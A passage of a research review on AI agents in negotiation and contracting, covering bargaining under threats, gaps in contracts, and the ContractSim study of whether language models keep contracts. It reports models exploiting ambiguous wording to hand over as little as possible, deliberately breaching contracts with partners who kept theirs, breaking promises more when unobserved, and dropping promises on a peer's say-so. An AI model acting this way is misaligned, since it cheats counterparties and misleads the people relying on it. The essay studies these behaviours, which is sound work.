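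Even a few agents that give in can make demanding a higher price profitable. Suppose one buyer in ten accepts any price up to 100, and the rest accept 90 with a probability just under 2/3. A seller that always demands 90 gains 30 from the first buyer and nearly 20 on average from each of the others. Its overall average is about 21, more than the 20 it would get by asking for 80. To deter the seller, the other nine would have to accept 90 only about 63 percent of the time, so they would lose more deals because of someone else's weak agent.

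*CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026), by the Center on Long-Term Risk, set off an exchange about whether it makes sense to threaten an agent known to follow the policy. Samin argues that it does not. The reply was that the other side may have made its commitment earlier, when it expected a different policy. This seems a serious problem for commercial agents, since a company may fix its agent's instructions long before it knows whom the agent will meet.

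Second offers also cause trouble. Suppose someone must divide $10 with you, offers you $1, and promises an equal split if you refuse. Under the lottery, you accept the $1 a little over half the time, so the other side averages about $7. You could prevent this by making every refusal final, but then you would also miss genuinely better offers, such as one from a seller whose other buyer has dropped out. Samin's solution is to explain the policy first, reject early offers, and use the lottery only once the other side will not improve its offer, though an agent cannot easily tell when that is.

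### Hidden gains

The calculation also requires knowing what the other side stands to gain. Suppose the seller's cost is 60, but the seller persuades the buyer's agent that the cost is 76. The surplus then appears to be 24 and the fair price 88, so the buyer's agent accepts 88 every time and the seller gains 28. A suspicious agent makes the opposite mistake. If the seller's cost is 76 but the buyer's agent believes it is 60, the agent will refuse an honest price of 88 almost three times in ten.

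People exploit this kind of ignorance too. In the experiment reported in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, buyers who valued the goods highly made low offers, as if the goods were worth little to them. Sellers accepted these offers when they did not know how much the buyers valued the goods.

Samin advises against giving in to a threat if you know nothing about the other side's payoffs. In ordinary trade this could be very costly, because an honest seller rarely proves its costs. Yudkowsky adds that the calculation must include the other side's alternatives. Refusing a seller does little to deter it if another buyer is waiting to pay the same price.

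### Agreeing on a norm before bargaining

Agents could avoid many of these losses by choosing a principle before they know whom it will favour. In an experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, each of 34 groups of five students had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before its members learned their own income classes. The options included maximising the average, maximising the lowest income, and maximising the average subject to a guaranteed minimum. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) adapts this experiment for AI agents.

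Choosing a rule without knowing whether one will be the buyer or the seller removes self-interest but not every disagreement. An agent choosing this way would expect an average gain of 7 from A and 6 from B, but it might still prefer B if it cared more about avoiding the risk of gaining only 4 under A. Also, a buyer's agent usually knows that it represents a buyer. The method would suit large firms better because they often buy in some deals and sell in others, and could choose one rule for both.

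Language models already fall back on some shared rules, though not always good ones. According to *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), negotiating models asked for identical quantities of a shared resource in 12.5 percent of rounds. In nearly half of those rounds, an unequal division would have produced a better joint outcome because the models' projects had different needs. In an experiment reported in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), different models played a game with two equilibria, each favouring one player. The equilibrium they reached depended on which seat each model occupied, not on which models were playing. The favoured option was also listed first, so the order of the prompt may explain the result. Such a convention can avoid deadlock, but it is hard to defend as fair.

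Agents can also make rules while they bargain. The coding agents in *SCARCE* (2026), which bargained for time on a shared computing cluster, proposed rules during negotiations and later cited them instead of bargaining again. They often let short, read-only jobs go first. They also claimed urgency to get time, which again gives an agent a reason to exaggerate.

If agents published their norms in advance, they could look for common ground before they bargain. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) studies players who can read each other's conditional strategies, so two players with similar rules for cooperating can recognise each other. In a 2013 tournament for programs that could read their opponents' code, however, analysing the code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that agents built on language models could instead make commitments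 to each other in terms of values. It leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to hold a principle.

A different approach does not require agreement about fairness. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies agents that keep their original demands but add a clause for renegotiation. If the demands clash and both agents have the clause, each proposes outcomes that would be better for both, and they adopt one if their proposals match. Under certain conditions, neither agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely. With the two delivery schedules, the buyer would get at least 6 and the seller at least 4. The paper also shows that the method cannot guarantee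 more than the complete-concession outcome.

An easy way out of deadlock may encourage agents to make bigger demands. According to the agenda, an agent will therefore want assurance that the other side would have demanded just as much without the clause. This is hard to prove because it concerns a situation that never arose. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe improvements that rely on commitments others can verify only afterwards, and finds that even deciding whether such an improvement exists can be computationally hard. The work is still mostly theoretical. By mid-2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk had published a brief report on whether current models would make commitments that rule out such improvements (*Summer Update 2026*).

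## What an agent should do when the contract is silent

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, with no clause on hurricanes. Suppose a hurricane destroys the seller's crop on Sunday. Read literally, the contract still obliges the seller to deliver, so the seller's agent has until Tuesday to decide whether to buy replacement peas, cancel, or offer something in between.

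### Terms that nobody wrote down

When a contract is silent, people can usually rely on implied terms, which are obligations that custom or a court adds to what the parties wrote. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate them with a worker who earns a fixed amount for every box she carries across a room. If a vase stands in her path, she walks around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

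Both sides know roughly how an outsider would fill the gaps in a contract, so signing an incomplete one is less risky. The worker can expect that she must avoid breaking things but need not finish the job if her employer locks her out.

A fixed rule against breaking things would not give the robot the same judgment. If the boxes contained medical equipment that patients urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase, unless the patients considered it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want agents that can predict which actions the community would condemn in the circumstances, and that weigh this condemnation against an action's benefits, as guilt leads people to do. They think programming a community's norms into an agent is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

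Learning these norms differs from learning what the principal wants, since a seller might be happy to keep the $200 and deliver nothing. An agent in the pea trade would need to know how traders usually treat a failed crop. Language models have probably learned some of this from text in which people argue about such cases, but they also need a reason to act on it.

### What incentives cannot reach

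Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that fines and bonuses, however well designed, sometimes can't fully supply that reason.

Suppose a quarter of a seller's deliveries contain fragile goods, and both sides know which ones. Careful driving costs the seller 5. It is worth 12 to the buyer if the goods are fragile and nothing if they aren't. Damage appears only months later and could have other causes, so nobody can prove how the seller drove.

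In the model, a state ω describes the facts that matter to the deal, here whether the goods are fragile. W*(ω) is the largest total gain the parties could achieve in that state. A mechanism M is any set of fines, bonuses, restrictions or recommendations, but it must treat states alike if the contract cannot tell them apart. Self-interested agents then settle on an equilibrium, and W_M(ω) is the total gain in the best equilibrium available. The cooperation gap is the average shortfall:

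Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W_M(ω)]

The theorem is that Δ(M) > 0 for every mechanism M, provided that under every mechanism, states in which no best outcome is an equilibrium occur with positive probability. The proof follows almost directly from this condition. The shortfall is never negative and is positive in those states, so its average, Δ(M), must be positive.

The more informative part of the paper identifies two cases in which the condition holds. In the first, a breach leaves the same evidence as performance. Any fine or bonus must then be the same for careful and careless driving, so it doesn't affect the seller's choice between them, and the seller still saves 5 by being careless. Each fragile delivery produces a net loss of 12 − 5 = 7, which averages 7/4 = 1.75 over all deliveries. In the second, the buyer can prove the breach, but the largest possible penalty is smaller than the seller's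 gain from it.

The result does not apply if a contract can cover everything that matters, or if unlimited payments can be tied to the right outcome. Economists disagree about how much gaps in contracts matter in theory. Maskin and Tirole argued in 1999 that parties who can forecast their payoffs and commit never to renegotiate can write the contract in terms of those payoffs, without describing the events. Critics doubt that real parties can make such a commitment.

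Concern for others can close the gap. Huang and colleagues give each agent the objective

V = u + λW

where u is its own payoff, W is the total for everyone, and λ is the weight it puts on that total. With fragile goods, careful driving lowers the seller's own payoff by 5 and raises the total by 7, so the seller takes care if 7λ ≥ 5, or λ ≥ 0.71. This costs the seller 1.25 per delivery on average and gives the buyer 3. A buyer who trusted the seller to take care could pay 2 more per delivery, and both would gain. But the seller has to know which goods are fragile. Likewise, the pea seller's agent can weigh the buyer's interests only if it knows roughly what the peas are worth to the buyer.

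Huang and colleagues tested the idea on five language models, including GPT-5.4. In one set of games, two agents each chose whether to cooperate and whether to make a high or low effort. An enforced contract could depend on whether they cooperated, but not on their effort. The table gives the percentage of prisoner's dilemma games that ended with the best total outcome, averaged over the five models.

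| | Told to maximise own payoff | No instruction on whose payoff to maximise | Told to maximise the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 9 | 99.5 |
| Unenforced agreement | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Enforced contract | 39 | 87 | 99.9 |

Under an enforced contract, selfish agents cooperated in 82 percent of games but often cut their effort, which the contract could not control. When the game had no hidden effort, the shortfall under enforced contracts fell from 60 percentage points to 16, a difference that could be due to chance.

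The last column is unsurprising, since these agents followed their prompt. The middle column is more interesting. Without a contract, four of the five models played almost like purely selfish agents, and Huang and colleagues conclude that designers must deliberately add concern for others. Yet an unenforced agreement raised the share of best outcomes from 9 to 89 percent. Models seem to keep their promises when they aren't told to be selfish, at least in short games.

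In a longer game, agents fished from a shared pond. Replacing selfish agents with cooperative ones raised the total catch by about 120 units, while an unenforced agreement raised it by about 30. A single selfish agent could still ruin the pond and do better than the others. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's code or instructions before they cooperate. Agents could also stop dealing with those who exploit them. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites an experiment in which the cooperation rate rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents could cut their links to defectors.

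In all these games, the outcome that was best for the agents combined was also fair and best for each agent. The games therefore don't show what a cooperative agent should do after a hurricane, when somebody has to bear a loss.

### What the parties would have agreed

One approach, virtual bargaining, is to do what the affected parties would have agreed to if they had discussed the matter. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tests whether people reason this way when deciding if someone may break a rule.

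In their first study, 360 participants read about a rich stranger who offers a man named Hank money to alter his neighbour's property, for example by painting the mailbox blue or demolishing the house. The offers ranged from $100 to $1 million, and in one version the stranger instead threatened the life of Hank's son. A separate group said how much compensation they would want for each kind of damage. Participants found it more acceptable for Hank to agree when the offer was larger and when the separate group wanted less compensation. Many thought Hank should give his neighbour half the money. Others chose amounts that closely followed the compensation the separate group had asked for.

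In the second study, Hank could paint the house of a stranger called Steve for $1 million, while another stranger, Carol, had just had her house painted by mistake. Participants could have Hank give the money to charity, as someone who only wanted to do the most good overall might, but only 1.8 percent chose this. About 42 percent wanted Hank to accept and pay Steve alone, and nobody wanted him to pay Carol alone. This fits the idea of an imagined bargain, because Hank would need Steve's consent but not Carol's.

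Two further studies described the neighbour as either reasonable or unreasonable. The first, with 145 people, was inconclusive. In the second, with 582, participants were clearly more willing to let Hank paint the house and share the money when the neighbour was reasonable. They seem to have imagined bargaining with that particular person rather than an average one.

Not everyone reasons like this. In the first study, about 60 percent of participants rejected every case they saw, as a strict rule about property would require. The experiments were also about broken rules rather than gaps in contracts, so applying their results to the peas goes beyond what they tested.

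Suppose the peas are worth $300 to the buyer, and replacements cost $500 after the hurricane. If the seller delivers anyway, it loses $300 and the buyer gains $100. Before signing, when the chance of a hurricane was 1 percent, a promise to deliver regardless would have cost the seller $3 on average and been worth $1 to the buyer. If the two sides had discussed it then, they would have left it out. The seller's agent should therefore cancel the delivery and return any money the buyer has paid.

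If the buyer is a caterer who would lose $700 without the peas, the same promise would have been worth $5 to the caterer. The parties would have included the promise for a slightly higher price, so the agent should buy replacements, provided the seller knew about the caterer's situation when it set the price. Rotten peas are an easier case because no sensible buyer would have agreed to pay for them.

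The answer also depends on when the imagined conversation takes place. If it happens after the hurricane, the seller has already promised to deliver. By releasing the seller, the first buyer would give up $100 and save the seller $300, so both would gain if the seller paid the buyer anything between those amounts. If they split the gain equally, the seller would pay $200, whereas in the conversation before signing the seller would owe nothing.

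Hank's case is like the later conversation, since the stranger has already arrived and the neighbour plainly owns the house. But if we imagined the later conversation for the pea contract, we would be assuming that the buyer has a right to peas after a hurricane, which is what the parties disagree about. For a gap in a contract, it therefore seems better to imagine the parties talking before they signed.

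*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) reserves virtual bargaining for situations where the parties cannot actually negotiate. Two AI agents can usually negotiate within seconds. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats real bargaining as the method that uses more resources and considers when a decision justifies it. Agents need few resources to negotiate, but the imbalance of power after the hurricane remains. A buyer's agent that hears from the seller on Sunday may demand nearly $300 to release the seller. The seller's agent should still ask, if only to learn what the peas are worth to the buyer. The imagined bargain gives both agents a standard for what they can reasonably demand.

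### Whether cheaper drafting will remove the gaps

None of this would be necessary if the contract had a hurricane clause, and a language model can write one at almost no cost. The commentary *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) suggests that AI could therefore make contracts nearly complete, but it also gives reasons for doubt. There may be too many contingencies to compute, a court may not accept an agent's logs as proof, and American states allow only lawyers to draft contracts for other people.

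Rinehart draws on *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025), which separates two costs. Drafting costs arise before anyone performs the contract, and proof costs arise afterwards, when one side has to show what the other did. In the model, the buyer pays for drafting whenever the contract distinguishes between two possible actions, even if the seller takes neither. The buyer pays for proof only in connection with the action the seller takes.

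Corrao and colleagues prove that even tiny drafting costs make the best contract coarse, meaning that it distinguishes only a finite number of performance levels out of a continuous range. Suppose the buyer considers adding a quality level between two neighbouring ones a distance t apart. The new level matters only for sellers whose ideal quality lies near it, and their number is roughly proportional to t. The benefit from each of them is at most proportional to t², so the total benefit shrinks like t³, while the drafting cost shrinks only like t². Halving the distance therefore cuts the benefit to about an eighth but the cost only to about a quarter, so once the levels are close enough together, adding another is not worth the drafting cost.

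Proof costs work differently because the buyer pays them only for what the seller actually does, so they act like an extra cost of production. They may lead the buyer to ask for a different quality, but they give it no reason to merge levels. If drafting is free, the best contract typically has infinitely many levels, even when proof is expensive.

Rinehart's summary goes slightly further than the theorem. He writes that proof costs "lead to complete contracts", but the theorem shows only that they don't prevent them, and any drafting cost makes the contract coarse again. He also attributes coarseness to the number of distinctions growing with the square of the number of levels, but in the original, the total cost of K evenly spaced levels is proportional to (K − 2)/(K − 1), which approaches a limit as K grows. Buyers stop adding levels because the benefit of each new level shrinks faster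 than its cost.

Corrao and colleagues also work out an example in which a buyer sets effort levels for a contractor. The best number of levels is within one of

1 + β²/(12ακ)

where κ is the drafting cost of each distinction, and α and β describe how costly effort is to the contractor. With α = β = 1 and κ = 1/32, the best contract has four levels. If AI made drafting ten times cheaper, it would have 27 or 28, and if AI made it a hundred times cheaper, about 268. That is still a finite number, but few people would call such a contract vague. In this example, cheap drafting removes most of the coarseness in practice, although the theorem rules out removing all of it.

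The model assumes a buyer who knows which distinctions are worth making in a contract. Language models cannot yet draft contracts that well. In the fishing game, the agents often set catch limits far below what the pond could sustain, and they renegotiated inefficient contracts in only 12 percent of rounds. The sales contracts that language models write also often lack contingency clauses.

### Filling the gap in one's own favour

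An agent that is allowed to fill gaps in a contract can fill them in its principal's favour. Levine and colleagues raise the same concern about people, who might persuade themselves that a neighbour secretly wants bleach on his lawn. A seller's agent could similarly assume that the buyer would have excused a late delivery after light rain.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) found something similar in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*. They told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible while complying with a user's requests. The user then asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, even though it always recognised, when asked separately, that the user wanted more than one. It was no more generous when it had 10,000 objects or when they were nearly worthless, whereas people would probably not bother with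 a loophole to keep something of so little value.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and several that reason at length before answering did not exploit the loophole. But a seller's agent will often have similar instructions, to keep costs down and comply with the contract. It may understand what the buyer meant and still deliver the least that the words allow.

A rule that agents must follow the text and never fill gaps would still favour one party. A literal reading favours the buyer after the hurricane, and it favoured the model in the experiment with the rings. An agent could instead refer every gap to its principal, but the principal has the same interest in a convenient reading.

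A better safeguard is to test whether an agent reads the same gap the same way from both sides. Choi and colleagues ran a version of this test by giving models an ambiguous tax rule twice, with the high and low tax rates swapped, so that a model could get the lower rate both times only by changing its interpretation. A company could give its agent the hurricane case once as the seller and once as the buyer. If the agent excuses the seller only when it represents the seller, it is not imagining a fair bargain. An agent that knew about the test could behave well during it and not at other times, so the company would also need to check past decisions.

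Agents could also exchange reasons that the other side can examine. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* proposes modeling virtual bargaining as a structured argument, in which each objection must concern the interests of an affected individual and apply to anyone in the same position. "Replacements cost $500" would count as such an objection, and the buyer's agent could check it against market prices.

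The principal's own interests also limit how far an agent should exploit gaps. A buyer who notices that the seller reads every gap in its own favor can take its next order elsewhere or shade its own performance, though it may never discover careless driving. Courts can help in larger disputes because a judge has no stake in either reading. But a dispute over $200 worth of peas isn't worth taking to court, so in small contracts the agents' own readings will usually stand.

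## ContractSim: do language models keep the contracts they negotiate?

An agent can read a contract fairly and still decide not to perform it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation called ContractSim to measure how often this happens. Language models negotiate a supply contract in ordinary English and, in a separate test, carry one out over several weeks with no court to punish a breach. The models were prompted to maximise their own gains, and they broke contracts with partners who had kept their side in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role.

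### A contract as a limit on behaviour

ContractSim models contracting as a two-stage game. In the first stage, a customer and a supplier exchange messages and proposals until the customer accepts a contract, one of them walks away or time runs out. In the second, the customer decides how much to pay and the supplier decides how much to deliver. Only the customer knows what the goods are worth to it, and only the supplier knows how risky its supplies are.

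To score the second stage, the simulation needs a precise idea of what it means to keep a contract written in English. A language model translates each contract into a test that any course of events either passes or fails. A supplier can't always guarantee a pass, because its ingredients may spoil. Sajja and colleagues therefore count a plan as compliant if, when the other side does its part,

P(contract kept) ≥ 0.95.

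In the delivery example, a seller whose van breaks down 3 percent of the time can comply just by setting out on time. If the van breaks down 10 percent of the time, the seller needs a better plan, such as booking a second van. If no plan reaches 95 percent, the seller should not have signed.

Three computed players serve as benchmarks and opponents. The complier follows the most profitable plan that keeps the contract, whatever the other side does. The exploiter ignores the contract and does what earns the most against a complier, which in ContractSim means never paying or never delivering. The conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, then stops for good. The study treats the conditional complier as its model of good conduct because it cooperates without being easy to exploit.

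A self-interested party that could gain from a breach may still comply to protect future business, as in the earlier example of repeated deliveries. It can also have a reason to comply in a single deal. A buyer who can tell what the seller intends will pay 80 only if the seller intends to deliver. A seller that can commit itself to delivering therefore gains 20, while one that intends to keep the money never gets the order and gains nothing. This requires a seller that carries out its plan even when it could later profit from dropping it, and a buyer who can see the plan.

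The prospect of the partner refusing the deal or retaliating may not deter small breaches near the end of a contract. Suppose the buyer pays in ten instalments of 8, the last one after the seller has delivered everything. If the buyer withholds that instalment, the seller still gains 72 − 60 = 12, so it would prefer the deal to no deal even if it expected the breach. The seller also can't retaliate by withholding goods, because it has already delivered them all.

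### Eleven weeks of catering

In the main setting, a caterer supplies pizza, pasta and soup over 11 weeks. The customer has $200 and pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in the five even-numbered weeks. Six versions of the game differ in how much the dishes are worth, how much capital the caterer has and how uncertain its supplies are. In the most volatile versions, ingredient prices change from week to week, as little as half of an order may arrive, and leftovers may spoil. Only the caterer sees any of this. After signing, the two sides cannot talk, renegotiate or give refunds.

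One contract from the performance test calls for two of each dish in every delivery week, for $180 in total. The six payments are $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. After the fourth payment, the caterer has received $173 and still owes two deliveries. It is due only $7 more, and the ingredients for those deliveries cost at least $32 unless it has some in stock. A caterer that cares only about money will stop delivering at that point. If it does deliver, the customer has a smaller temptation not to pay in the last week, when it has all its food and still owes $6.

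### Agreements that left someone worse off

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine pairings, three times in each version of the game. Of these 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement. Without uncertainty, the contracts were close to the best possible. In the four versions with little or no uncertainty, every pairing produced contracts that benefited both sides. In the volatile versions, only three of the nine pairings did so when dishes had low value, and seven did when dishes had high value.

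A careless contract easily loses money in the low-value version. The customer's weekly minimum is one of each dish, which is worth $21 to it. The caterer needs two units each of mozzarella, basil and tomato, which cost $12 on average if everything arrives. But it must order four of each to be certain of receiving two, which raises the cost to $24. The caterer can use any surplus the following week if it doesn't spoil.

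Fifteen percent of the agreements left at least one side worse off than no deal would have. Telling the models to accept only contracts they expected to benefit from made no significant difference, so they probably misjudged the risks.

Contingency clauses could have helped, but the models rarely wrote them unless a prompt suggested them. Such a clause could let the caterer replace one dish with others or make up a shortfall the following week, or let the customer deduct the price of the missing food from its next payment. When a prompt suggested these clauses, the models wrote more of them, but the contracts became hardly any more reliable.

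A simple bargaining program also reached better contracts than the models. It starts with a high demand, lowers it as the deadline approaches, and makes counteroffers by randomly varying the other side's last proposal. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because Sajja and colleagues compared its best contracts from many runs with different settings with each model pairing's average over three negotiations.

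### Breaking a contract with a partner who keeps it

Sajja and colleagues generated 180 new contracts for this test instead of using the ones the models had negotiated. They gave each contract to a fresh copy of a model, which played against one of the three computed players. The test therefore shows how models treat contracts they are given, and they might treat contracts they negotiated themselves differently. Of the 4,860 games, 3,240 included a language model. In the rest, the computed players played each other.

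The table shows how often each model broke the contract first in games against the conditional complier. Another language model read the reasoning behind these breaches and judged whether they were deliberate.

| Model | Defected as customer (% of games) | Deliberate (% of classified breaches) | Defected as supplier (% of games) | Deliberate (% of classified breaches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2 | 89.6 | 41.7 | 89.3 |
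| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4 | 96.3 | 16.1 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0 | 94.9 | 28.9 | 50.0 |

Customers typically withheld the last payment once they had all the goods. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 83 percent of payment weeks. It gained an average of $22 more than a conditional complier with the same contracts, which gained about $144. The figure for its deliberate breaches is less certain than the others because 63 of its 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning.

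Suppliers broke contracts for more varied reasons. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then worked out that losing those payments was cheaper than continuing to deliver. Gemini's breaches as a supplier were mostly planning failures, such as running out of ingredients or cash. Only 8 of its 180 games contained a breach classified as deliberate, compared with 67 of Claude's.

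The models defected about as often on contracts a careful player could keep 95 percent of the time as on those it could keep only 55 percent of the time. The difficulty of the contracts therefore does not explain the defections. Clauses that made a contract easier to keep also did little to reduce them.

In these rates, a missing payment of $1 counts the same as a complete failure to deliver. The models met between 83 and 96 percent of their weekly obligations to partners who had kept theirs. The harm also depends on who defects. A customer that keeps the last $6 gains what the supplier loses, but a supplier that stops delivering can reduce their combined gains. In the contract above, the last two deliveries are worth $140 to the customer and would cost the supplier less than that to make, even at the highest prices. The contract does not require a supplier that backs out to compensate the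 customer.

The contracts made breach tempting. Sajja and colleagues chose terms that maximised the total expected gain if both sides complied, and these terms paid some suppliers most of the money early. A supplier that took the first payment and never delivered earned $56 on average from a conditional complier, while one that kept the contract earned $49. That difference could be due to chance, but the threat to stop paying clearly did little to deter such a supplier. Smaller, more evenly spread payments would have given both sides more to lose by breaching.

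### Partners who never perform

The models mostly stopped cooperating with partners who exploited them. When the supplier delivered nothing, models playing the customer withheld at least one payment in 89.5 to 100 percent of the games where they had the chance. When the customer never paid, models playing the supplier always stopped delivering at some point, but some were slow to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing as a supplier, while Gemini lost about $11 per game and Claude about $20.

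As a customer, Claude was also the most likely to keep paying after a supplier's first failure, making about 22 percent of the payments that then fell due. This money is wasted if the supplier is an exploiter, although some patience may be worthwhile if the failure is an honest mistake. As a supplier, however, Claude was the most likely of the three to break a contract with a partner who had kept it.

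### Telling the models to comply

Sajja and colleagues then added short instructions to the prompts. In one, they told the model to avoid being the first to break the contract, and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. In another, they told it that it was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same partner. These instructions reduced unilateral defection to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. Even the computed supplier failed in 2.8 percent of games through bad luck.

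Advice to plan ahead had no significant effect on its own, so the prohibition probably caused most of the effect. The repeated-game instruction worked even though no further contracts followed. A model that checked whether its partner could offer more business might be harder to persuade.

With both instructions, customers' gains fell to roughly what a conditional complier earned, though Gemini did slightly better because it still sometimes defected. Suppliers' profits fell well below what a conditional complier earned. For customers, complying mostly means paying what they owe, but the suppliers' lower profits also seem to reflect poor planning that their breaches had hidden. Even before the new instructions, suppliers' average profit was only $40 to $45 after subtracting gains from the weeks when they broke the contract, compared with $49 for the computed supplier.

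A company's agent earns more without such instructions, so the company might prefer to leave them out. Sajja and colleagues conclude that reliable performance will need real institutional incentives, and automatic enforcement is one candidate.

### Obedience or disposition

The prompt for the performance test told each customer to act in a way that "maximizes your private utility" and each supplier to maximise its profit, but it did not tell them to honour the contract. A model that broke the contract may just have been following instructions. The large effect of a short prohibition supports this reading, as does the experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which unenforced agreements usually worked unless the prompt told the models to maximise their own payoff.

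Every version of ContractSim tells the agent to maximise profit, so its defection rates are weak evidence of how an agent would behave for a principal who simply asked it to manage a contract. They are better evidence of how an agent behaves when a company tells it to maximise profit and forgets to mention its obligations, which is a plausible situation.

Obedience can't explain everything, however, because the same instruction had very different effects on different models. A customer in this game loses nothing by withholding the last payment, since no deliveries follow, so a perfectly obedient maximiser would withhold it whenever one was due. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this, but Claude Opus 5 defected in only 27 percent of its games as a customer, so it usually paid money that its instructions gave it no reason to pay. It may have learned to honour debts, or it may often have failed to notice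 that it could keep the money.

Training may explain part of this. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that the company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. On a scale of trust, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66. But a single ranking of companies would not predict the ContractSim results, because Claude was the most reliable customer and the least reliable supplier.

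Other experiments have combined the instruction to maximise with promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games, each played once. Each model was told what it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases.

Many of these broken promises hurt nobody. In one game, players decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half of them go. A model that has announced it will stay at home can gain $10 by going if few others plan to, without crowding the bar. Models broke their promises 73 percent of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38 percent of the time when they could gain only by making the group worse off. The second situation is closer to a breach of contract.

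The experimenters had also assigned the announcements, so the models broke promises that they had not chosen to make. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. This is doubtful, since people often feel more bound by promises they made themselves, and models may have learned the same tendency. In most cases, the models' stated reasoning showed little or no awareness that they were breaking a promise. The customers in ContractSim were usually aware that they were breaking their contracts, perhaps because their instructions contained the full contract and its payment dates.

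Models that wrote their own promises kept them much more often in an experiment by Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. In each of 20 rounds, five agents received 20 tokens and could put some into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. An agent got back only 0.32 tokens for each token it contributed, and the prompt told it to maximise its earnings, so it had reason to promise a lot and give nothing. The models still kept most of their public promises. Qwen Plus, the worst, broke 13.3 percent of them, not counting small shortfalls.

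Agents seem to have kept more of their promises when they were being watched. In some versions, a manager could punish individual agents. When everyone could see the punishments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 broke no promises. When the manager punished anonymously, the three models broke between 2 and 4.3 percent. Agents also sometimes privately offered each other rewards for votes in the election of a manager, and they fulfilled only 18 percent of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace. The researchers ran each version at most five times, so the small differences between models mean little, but the gap between public promises and private deals is large.

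An instruction to maximise earnings therefore does not always lead agents to break promises. It led to much less promise-breaking in a repeated game with public promises than in ContractSim, where the parties dealt only once and nobody else would hear of a breach. Many agents will make deals under conditions closer to ContractSim's, for example when they buy from a seller they will never use again.

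### No way to ask for more time

The business people Macaulay interviewed usually handled trouble by telephone. In ContractSim, a caterer that runs out of tomatoes can't warn the customer, offer extra pasta or ask for another week. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* uses the term "agreement abandonment" only for cases where an agent breaks a public commitment without first revising, retracting or renegotiating it. ContractSim cannot distinguish abandonment from a failure that the agent would have tried to resolve if it could have contacted the other party.

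The ban on talking matters most for suppliers that ran into difficulties, so Gemini's defection rate as a supplier might fall considerably if it could talk to the customer. Claude might also have asked for better terms when its remaining payments no longer covered its costs, although the customer would have had reason to suspect a bluff. The ban is a much weaker excuse for customers that withheld the last payment, because they had received their goods and had nothing to renegotiate.

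Talking can also make people more cooperative. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot. A single exchange of messages before the game raised cooperation from 49 to 84 percent, while chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half their threats to punish.

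If models respond similarly, an exchange of promises at the start may matter more than permission to talk later. The performance test also left out such promises, since each model received a finished contract and had never spoken to its partner. A better test would let the same two agents negotiate a contract, perform it and talk when something goes wrong, with and without the instruction to maximise.

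### Promises that fail without a motive

An agent can also break a promise without gaining anything. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that in 8 to 64 percent of runs, five models with no policy to follow dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. Some larger models also accepted cancellations too readily. Without a policy, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol dropped a promise in 89 and 83 percent of runs after a peer told them to, mostly without asking anyone. If a seller's agent behaved like this, a colleague could get it to cancel a delivery that only the buyer had the right to call off. Both models checked first more often when they had a policy.

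*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that make promises their own setup prevents them from keeping. For example, an agent might promise to check on Friday that a delivery has arrived, even though no program will restart it then. The agent may fully intend to keep its word, so prohibiting breach would not help. Its operator would have to schedule the check or stop the agent from promising it.

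## Accident or cheating: responding to failure in repeated dealings

A promise broken by accident can look the same as one broken for profit. If a delivery due on Friday has not arrived by Monday, the buyer cannot tell from the delay alone whether the seller's van broke down or the seller sent the goods to a customer who paid more.

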